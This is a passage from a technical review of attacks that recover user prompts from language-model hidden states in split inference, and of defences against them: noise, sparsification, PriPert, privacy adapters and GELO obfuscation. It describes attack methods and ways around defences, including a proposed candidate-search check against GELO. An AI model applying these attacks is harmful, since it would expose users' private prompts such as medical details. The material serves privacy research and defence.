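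Both studies compare last states from different prompts, but the candidate search has to tell apart different tokens that follow the same text. At the first layer, a last state mostly reflects its own token, so two prompts that end in a full stop have very similar last states. Later layers add context and move these states apart, as in the two-token example. This separation helps an attacker who reads only the last state, but it doesn't show that "gold" and "silver" become easier to tell apart when they follow the same words.

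Distances can also grow between states that a classifier should group together. If two uses of "gold" move apart as quickly as "gold" and "silver" do, the two words become no easier to tell apart. Token clusters can therefore spread and overlap while the smallest distance increases. Gupta and Shenk found a similar pattern for prompts about short and long periods of time. The distances between average states for different periods grew with depth in all seven models. But the Fisher ratio, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, peaked in the first third of the layers and then fell.

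Growing distances could help explain why single-state decoders do better at middle layers than at shallow ones. They don't explain why *Rep2Text* starts to do worse after depth 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, since distances keep growing there. TBS also recovered less at depth 16 than at depth 8, and less at depth 32 than at depth 24.

Von Strauss's quantisation test is further evidence against this explanation. He rounded the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits, with a rounding step proportional to the largest value in the layer. This produced 1,713 pairs of identical states, mostly in deep layers, where uncorrected distances between states are greatest. Longer states are no easier to tell apart when the rounding error grows with their length.

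### An optimiser that works better at some layers

Missing information can't explain the TBS result, so the optimiser is the most likely cause. It is still unclear why the fit stalled earlier at depth 16.

Depth 16 is the midpoint of Llama-2-7B. Csordás and colleagues found a sharp change near the midpoint of a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, where most layers in the first half tended to cancel part of the existing state, while later layers tended to reinforce it. If Llama-2 behaves the same way, the layers between depths 16 and 24 might amplify differences that the optimiser needs to find the right tokens. This is speculative, because the two models differ in size and training, and reinforcing a state could also strengthen irrelevant differences.

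This explanation seems to apply less to trained decoders, which don't fit an input to each observed state. But training a decoder can also work better at some layers than at others. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each layer, so a layer could appear to hold less information because its adapter was poorly trained.

The design of that adapter may even put deep layers at a disadvantage. The adapter passes a normalised version of the state through a small network, then adds the unnormalised state to the output. Because the state's norm grows with depth, the added state can outweigh the network's output. The 16 vectors that the language model receives then start out almost identical, and training has to make them different.

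This would fit the decline after depth 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. It might also fit the late peak in Gemma-7B, if that model's norms grow as slowly as Gemma2-2B's. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* used a different adapter and found improvement up to the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although its texts and measure also differed. A simple test would be to normalise the copy as well and retrain the adapters.

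### Later states that suit a language-model decoder

The model uses the last state to choose the next token, so later layers might express information in a form that another language model can easily turn into text. This would fit the improvement with depth in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*.

*Rep2Text* provides little evidence that a model decodes its own states best, as it should if the decoder had to use the same internal format as the model under attack. At depth 10 of Llama-3.2-3B, ROUGE-1 was 46 when the model decoded its own states and 45 when Llama-3.1-8B decoded them. For Mistral-7B at the same depth, both Llama decoders scored 52, while Qwen decoders with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 48, 47 and 51. The adapter can evidently translate between models, although the choice of decoder still makes some difference.

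*Rep2Text* found that the best layer also varies between models when the decoder stays the same. If language models generally worked better with late states, the best layer would not vary this much.

Other comparisons keep the states the same and change the decoding method. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues also tested Activation Oracle and LatentQA, which train a language model to answer questions about a state directly. The table shows each method's best layer, counted from zero, and the average of its gist and detail scores there as a percentage of the maximum. The results for their own method are from the version in which each model decodes its own states, after preference training.

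| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: best layer | Score | Mistral-Small-24B: best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 27 | 42 | 19 | 50 |
| LatentQA | 27 | 48 | 39 | 52 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 31 | 61 | 39 | 59 |

All three methods use a language model, but their best layers for Mistral-Small-24B range from the middle of its 40 layers to the end. Later states may therefore suit certain training methods, but they don't suit language models in general. The best layer is also unstable when neighbouring layers score similarly, so a difference of four layers may mean little.

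### Layer type as well as depth

In image-recognition networks, depth can be a proxy for other differences between layers. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine networks. Recovery usually fell with depth, and in seven of the networks it fell from nearly 100% of the variance to between 10% and 40%. But layers that expanded the number of channels kept almost all of their input at every depth. How strongly a layer compressed its input predicted recovery more consistently than its depth did.

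The study measures the loss in one layer at a time, not the recovery of the original image, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how much of a prompt can be recovered. Layer type is also an unlikely explanation for the results on Llama models, whose layers all have the same structure and width. Layer type could matter in language models that alternate between attention to the whole text and attention to nearby tokens only. Sampling every fifth layer of such a model would mix the two types, and researchers might mistake the difference between them for an effect of depth.

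### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The TBS result is best for testing the first two explanations because the attack, model and prompts are the same at both depths. To test separation, a researcher would take 1,000 positions from those prompts, keep the correct preceding text and compute the state of every vocabulary token at depths 16 and 24, which requires about 32 million candidate evaluations. At each depth, the researcher would divide the distance between the correct token's state and the nearest other token's state by the norm. If separation causes the rise, this relative distance should increase most for the tokens that TBS gets wrong at depth 16 and right at depth 24.

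To test the optimiser, one could repeat the fit at both depths with several learning rates and starting points. If the gap disappeared with the best settings for each depth, the original settings would be the cause. The correct prompt reproduces the observed states almost perfectly, so a large mismatch after a failed fit means the optimiser got stuck before reaching a solution. A tiny mismatch means it found vectors that reproduce the states but don't belong to any token.

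Testing the third explanation requires a different experiment, because TBS has no language-model decoder. Researchers could train two decoders on the same single states from every layer. One would be a language model that writes the text, and the other would be a simple network that only predicts which tokens the text contains. Researchers should give both the same number of examples and use the same token-overlap score to evaluate them.

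| Test | If separation is the cause | If the optimiser is the cause | If the decoder is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance to the nearest rival token | Increases where recovery improves | Need not change with recovery | Need not change with recovery |
| Several learning rates and starting points | The better depth stays the same | The gap shrinks or reverses | Does not apply to TBS |
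| Language model and simple network on the same states | Both improve with depth | Depends on how each is trained | Only the language model improves |

The last test could be made more precise with a control from *Rep2Text*, in which Zhao and colleagues also trained a decoder to write each text with its words in reverse order. The decoder still recovered part of the text. If later states help mainly because they suit the way a language model writes, their advantage should shrink when the decoder writes backwards. If the advantage stays the same, the words themselves have probably become easier to extract.

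## How noise, split point and query limits change recovery

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker received hidden states exactly as the model computed them. In practice, rounding can change the states, and the user's device can deliberately distort them before sending them. SipIt still recovers the prompt exactly if the error stays below half the margin, but most other attacks have no such guarantee, so researchers have to measure how much error they tolerate.

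### Noise and missing values after five layers

Fan and colleagues tested two simple defences against ActInv, their gradient-descent attack. In both, the user's device runs five layers and changes only the output of the fifth. One defence adds Gaussian noise to every number in that output. The other, called sparsification, sets a fixed share of the numbers to zero, starting with the smallest.

The table gives token precision on AlpacaEval and GPT-4o's average rating of the server's replies, on a scale from 0 to 4.

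| Defence | Qwen3-0.6B: precision | Reply quality | Falcon3-1B: precision | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, variance 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| Noise, variance 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| Noise, variance 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |
| 50% set to zero | 92.9% | 2.36 | 94.3% | 0.89 |
| 70% set to zero | 69.6% | 1.84 | 88.4% | 0.49 |
| 90% set to zero | 27.8% | 1.62 | 34.4% | 0.53 |

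Neither defence gives the user both privacy and useful replies. On Falcon3-1B, the strongest noise makes the replies almost worthless, yet the attacker still recovers 79% of the tokens. The same noise stops the attack on Qwen3-0.6B, possibly because its hidden-state vectors are shorter, which would make the noise proportionally larger.

Larger models leaked more under the same damage. With 90% of the values set to zero, precision was 46% for Qwen3-30B and 28% for Qwen3-0.6B.

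How much recovery drops also depends on the attack. On Qwen3-8B, setting half the values to zero lowered the scores of ActInv and the attack by Qu and colleagues by about three points each, but reduced the token classifier's score from 43 to 19. SipIt recovers prompts exactly without noise, but noise with a variance of 0.1 lowered both its score and ActInv's to about 91 on the shortened prompts.

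### Depth with half the values missing

Fan and colleagues also varied the number of Qwen3-0.6B layers on the user's device. They set half the hidden-state values to zero in every run, because ActInv was too successful on intact states to show differences between layer counts.

| Depth | Precision, AlpacaEval | Precision, medical dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 99.6% |
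| 4 | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| 6 | 86.1% | 93.8% |
| 7 | 77.7% | 86.8% |

The sweep shows that the same share of missing values harms recovery more at greater depth. It does not show how depth affects recovery from intact states, because Fan and colleagues tested those only at depth 5. Precision on AlpacaEval there was 99.8%, the same as at depth 2 with half the values missing.

They suggest that recovery worsens with depth because each layer discards some information and because the fit becomes harder as the attacker works back through more layers. The first reason is doubtful for intact states, which should still identify the prompt at any depth. Every run had the same budget of 2,000 steps, so some of the errors at depth 7 may come from stopping too early. The sweep covers only the first quarter of the model's 28 layers, so extending the trend to deeper layers would be guesswork.

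### The perturbation amplification factor

To explain why ActInv tolerates so much damage, Fan and colleagues define the perturbation amplification factor (PAF). It should measure how much a small error in a layer's output grows when the attacker works back to the layer's input. For small changes, a layer behaves like its Jacobian matrix J, so a change Δ in the input produces a change δ ≈ ΔJ in the output. The formula is

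PAF = average over random δ of Σᵢ | ‖J‖ cos θᵢ / √(σᵢ + 1) |,

where σᵢ are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, and θᵢ is the angle between δJᵀ and the i-th eigenvector. According to the paper, a layer with a high PAF resists inversion and one with a low PAF is easy to invert.

PAF values in Falcon3-1B ranged from 0.12 to 5.3. The first normalisation layer had a PAF of 7.5 in Qwen3-0.6B but only 0.33 in Falcon3-1B. Activation functions had low values in all four models tested, and Fan and colleagues conclude that they are the weak points. Removing them made the model produce only meaningless characters, so it is not a usable defence.

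The ranking is unreliable, however, because the formula can give the wrong order even in the simplest case. If a layer multiplies a single number by 0.1, an output error of 0.01 corresponds to an input error of 0.1. The error grows tenfold, but the formula gives a PAF of about 0.1. If a layer multiplies by 10, errors shrink tenfold on the way back, yet the formula gives a higher PAF of about 1. This happens because the derivation mistakenly divides by √σᵢ instead of σᵢ.

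The paper's own test is consistent with this. Fan and colleagues removed one layer at a time and repeated the attack. The correlation between the removed layer's PAF and recovery was negative in all four models, from −0.59 to −0.81, although they had expected the attack to improve most when they removed a layer with a high PAF.

### Choosing which values to remove

PriPert, the defence that Fan and colleagues build on this analysis, relies on the sounder idea that errors of the same size can mislead the attacker by very different amounts, depending on their direction. The user's device uses the gradients of its own layers to score each number in the states. It then keeps the highest-scoring numbers and sets the rest to zero, aiming to push the attacker's reconstruction as far as possible from the real input.

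With half the values set to zero, PriPert reduced ActInv's precision on Qwen3-0.6B to 37%, compared with 93% for ordinary sparsification. The replies were also rated higher, at 2.92 instead of 2.36. On Qwen3-8B, the score for Qu and colleagues' attack fell from 96 to 46. PriPert helped less on Falcon3-1B, where the attacker still recovered 59% of the tokens and the replies scored only 1.19.

PriPert takes the device 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.0 second for ordinary sparsification. Protecting only names and other private terms, about 4% of the medical text, reduces PriPert's time to 1.2 seconds.

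These results may overstate the protection, because the attacker did not adapt to the defence. Fan and colleagues argue that ActInv's cosine distance already ignores the zeros, but this is only partly true. Suppose the real state is (4, 3) and the device sends (4, 0). The real state has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the sent state, while a wrong state of (5, 0) scores 1. Comparing only the surviving number would favour the real state.

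An attacker with the weights could do the same in a candidate search. Qwen3-0.6B's states have 1,024 numbers each, so 512 remain unchanged when PriPert removes half. Those may be enough to distinguish tokens, but the study did not test this.

Fan and colleagues also state a guarantee that a large enough perturbation makes the true token unrecoverable by nearest-token lookup. Their proof is based on how far the reconstruction moves, not in which direction. For example, if the true token is at 0 on a line and the other token is at 1, a reconstruction at −0.6 has moved more than half the distance between them but is still closest to the true token.

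### Noise before the first layer

Split-and-Denoise adds noise to the token embeddings, before any transformer layer runs. It uses a form of differential privacy in which smaller values of the parameter η mean more noise. Luo and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 against their classifier, which they trained on text that matched the prompts.

| η | Depth 1 | Depth 19 | Depth 36 | Output quality (BERTScore) |
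|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99.7% | 99.1% | 94.1% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 7.3% | 5.4% | 5.0% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 0.24 |

Depth makes almost no difference here because the noise is added to the embeddings, and no later layer can restore the information it removes. An accuracy of 5% is little or no better than always guessing the most common token.

The defence also reduced the model's output to strings such as "The" repeated over and over. Luo and colleagues treat a BERTScore below 0.5 as poor. They did not test weaker noise, so their experiment does not show whether it could protect the prompt while keeping the output usable.

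Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, tried smaller amounts of noise after each of the first four layers of Llama-2-7B and used perplexity to measure how much the noise worsened the model's predictions. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. On airline reviews, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered a classifier's accuracy from 88% to 76% and raised perplexity from 33 to 46. At 0.5, accuracy fell to 17%, but perplexity rose to 2,537.

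### A limit on token accuracy for any attack

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Noorbakhsh and colleagues therefore derive a limit from the amount of information the states contain. Let A be everything the attacker observes, xᵢ the token at position i, and p the probability that the attacker gets this token wrong. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, limits the uncertainty that remains after seeing A:

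H(xᵢ | A) ≤ 1 + p · log₂|V|.

If every token is equally likely in advance, the initial uncertainty is log₂|V| bits. The remaining uncertainty is then log₂|V| − I(A; xᵢ), where I(A; xᵢ) is the information that A contains about the token. Rearranging gives

accuracy at position i ≤ (I(A; xᵢ) + 1) / log₂|V|,

and the expected accuracy for the whole prompt is at most the average of these limits.

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, log₂|V| is about 17. To guarantee a recovery accuracy of at most 50%, a defence may leave no more than 0.5 × 17 − 1 ≈ 7.5 bits about each token. To guarantee at most 10%, it may leave only 0.7 bits. If the hidden states identify their tokens, they contain all 17 bits, and the formula gives a limit above 100%.

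The formula does not include the budget. An attacker with unlimited guesses, gradient steps and training examples still can't exceed the limit, because computation does not add information about the prompt to A. Repeated observations can add information if the device adds new random noise each time a user sends the same prompt, because an attacker who collects many copies can average the noise away. A therefore has to include all the copies.

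The assumption that all tokens are equally likely is a serious weakness, because real text is much more predictable. If an attacker's uncertainty about a token were only 10 bits before seeing the hidden states, the same derivation would allow the states to reveal just 0.5 bits about it, instead of 7.5, for a guarantee of 50%. A defence designed with the published formula could therefore leave far too much information in the states.

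### Adapters that discard information

The same theory explains why some defences fail. If a device adds a small learned correction to each state, and different states always remain different afterwards, an attacker can in principle undo the correction because no information is lost. In an experiment with such corrections, the classifier used during training fell to about 50% accuracy, but a new classifier trained from scratch recovered more than 85% of the tokens.

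Noorbakhsh and colleagues instead replace each state with the output of a small network called a privacy adapter. An adapter after each of the first four layers compresses the state's 4,096 numbers to as few as 256, then expands the result back to 4,096. During training, a classifier learns to predict the tokens from the adapters' output, while the adapters learn to make the classifier fail without degrading the model's predictions. A weight λ balances the adapters' two aims.

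The table shows a new classifier's accuracy on Llama-2-7B, followed by the perplexity. The adapters use 256 numbers and λ = 0.5. The last column, for Laplace noise with a scale of 0.1, comes from a separate comparison.

| Text | No defence | Adapters | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92% / 34 | 63% / 90 | 65% / 75 |
| Medical text | 89% / 26 | 54% / 60 | 61% / 32 |
| Legal text | 97% / 8 | 54% / 12 | 86% / 17 |

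The adapters are clearly better than simple noise on legal text, but hardly better on airline reviews. The paper's comparison makes them look stronger by listing about 51% for all three datasets. Those figures match the results for the classifier used during training, not the new classifier.

This protection comes from training against a particular classifier, which reads one position at a time, so an attacker who combines evidence from several positions might do better. The information limit alone does not guarantee protection, because 256 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 4,096 bits, far more than the 15 needed to identify a token in Llama-2's vocabulary.

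Counting exact tokens can also make the adapters look more protective than they are. With a weaker setting, the attacker reconstructed "What information do we have for patients with Gangrene?" as "What information do you have for individuals with gangrene?" Both "patients" and "Gangrene" count as protected, even though the reconstruction reveals the diagnosis.

### Moving the split deeper

Running more layers on the user's own device added little privacy when Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested it on medical text with no other defence. Their classifier recovered 84.7% of tokens from Llama-2-7B at depth 4, 80.7% at depth 8, 80.2% at depth 12 and 81.1% at depth 16. Moving the split from depth 4 to depth 16 therefore lowered the attacker's accuracy by less than four points. It also requires nearly 5 GB of extra memory on the device, because each layer has about 200 million weights, stored at 16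 bits each.

A deeper split helps more against an attacker who doesn't have the model's weights and can make only a few queries, since the limited-budget attack by Luo and colleagues loses most of its accuracy in deep layers. Greater depth can also make noise or missing values a more effective defense, as in the ActInv sweep. But if the attacker can test candidates on a copy of the model, a deeper split mainly makes each guess slower.

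### Limiting probes and live requests

A cap on queries works only if the attacker needs the live service.

| Attacker | What the live service must process | Effect of a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a classifier without the weights | At least one probe per vocabulary entry in the published attack | Lowers accuracy, mostly in deep layers |
| Tests guesses by response time | About 111 requests per recovered token | Limits how much text the attacker can recover |
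| Calibrates against reused scrambling secrets | Between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, once | Works only if the cap is very low |
| Has the weights and the captured states | Nothing | None |

A query cap must be strict to work against the classifier. Reducing the budget from 16 probes per vocabulary entry to one lowered the classifier's accuracy on Llama-3.2 from 95% to 87% at depth 1, from 70% to 51% at depth 9 and from 33% to 13% at depth 16. Price alone won't keep attackers under such a cap, because even 16 probes per entry would cost only about $3 to $5 at the commercial rates Luo and colleagues used. Attackers can also get around a cap by spreading probes over several accounts, and a cap introduced after the classifier is trained comes too late.

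Luo and colleagues suggest instead that a coordinator collect prompts of equal length from several users, shuffle them and submit them together, so that an attacker would not know which states belong to their own probes. This suits jobs that can wait, but not a network like Petals, where participants control their own inputs and expect an immediate answer.

Query limits don't affect an attacker who has the model's weights and has already captured the hidden states. The attacker can compute the state for each guess on their own hardware, without sending requests to the service. They can also keep the captured states and try again when a better attack or a faster computer becomes available. To protect the prompt, the user has to change the states before they leave the device or prevent the attacker from reading them.

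Encrypting the whole computation would do this, but it is very slow. Luo and colleagues cite a method that takes 14 minutes to produce one token with Llama-7B, about 840 times as long as ordinary inference.

### Fresh secrets for each batch

In *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, Belikov and Fedotov (2026) propose a lower-overhead way to conceal hidden states from an attacker who knows the weights. A protected graphics card sends only large matrix multiplications to an unprotected card and does the rest itself. The attacker can read everything in the unprotected card's memory.

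Before each handover, the protected card mixes the states of all tokens in the batch with a secret random matrix A. If H contains one state per row and W is a public weight matrix, the unprotected card receives U = AH and returns UW. The protected card then computes

A⁻¹(UW) = A⁻¹(AHW) = HW,

which is the correct result. With two tokens, the unprotected card might receive 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The protected card subtracts the second result from the first to get h₁W, but someone who does not know A can't tell which subtraction to make.

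GELO uses a new matrix for every batch, so what an attacker learns about one matrix doesn't help with the next. In one test, combining ten batches did not improve reconstruction. By contrast, when a scheme reuses its shuffling secrets, an attacker can calibrate once and recover many prompts. GELO also keeps the first few layers and the last one entirely on the protected card.

Mixing alone leaves statistical traces, so Belikov and Fedotov add random "shield" rows, which make up about 5% of the batch and are up to ten times as long as real states. Without strong shields, standard methods for separating mixed signals recovered some states almost perfectly. With the strongest shields, 95% of recovered states had a cosine similarity below about 0.28 to the real ones.

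Protection also weakens when a batch has fewer users, as it would on a service with little traffic. A neural network trained to undo the mixing did little better than chance on batches of 32 to 64 short texts, even without shields. With only four texts of 64 tokens each, it assigned up to 41% of its probability to the correct states despite the shields, compared with about 6.5% by chance.

Belikov and Fedotov say that their argument is not a cryptographic proof, and it may not rule out the candidate search. Because A is invertible, every real state is a linear combination of the rows the attacker sees. An attacker with the model's weights could compute the state for a candidate token and check whether it is such a combination. With 512 rows and 4,096 numbers per state, the correct state would pass this check up to rounding error, and a random vector would almost never pass. Shield rows do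 not remove this relationship, although their size could make rounding errors worse.

The paper does not test this attack. Mixing at least 4,096 rows at once should defeat the simple form of the check, because any vector would then pass.

In a test on one machine, GELO's extra computation increased running time by 20% to 33% for batches of up to 4,096 rows. In a working prototype with separate processes, throughput fell from 3,679 tokens per second to 669, mainly because of the time spent moving data between cards. GELO does not protect against attackers who test guesses by measuring response times, because they don't need to read the card's memory.
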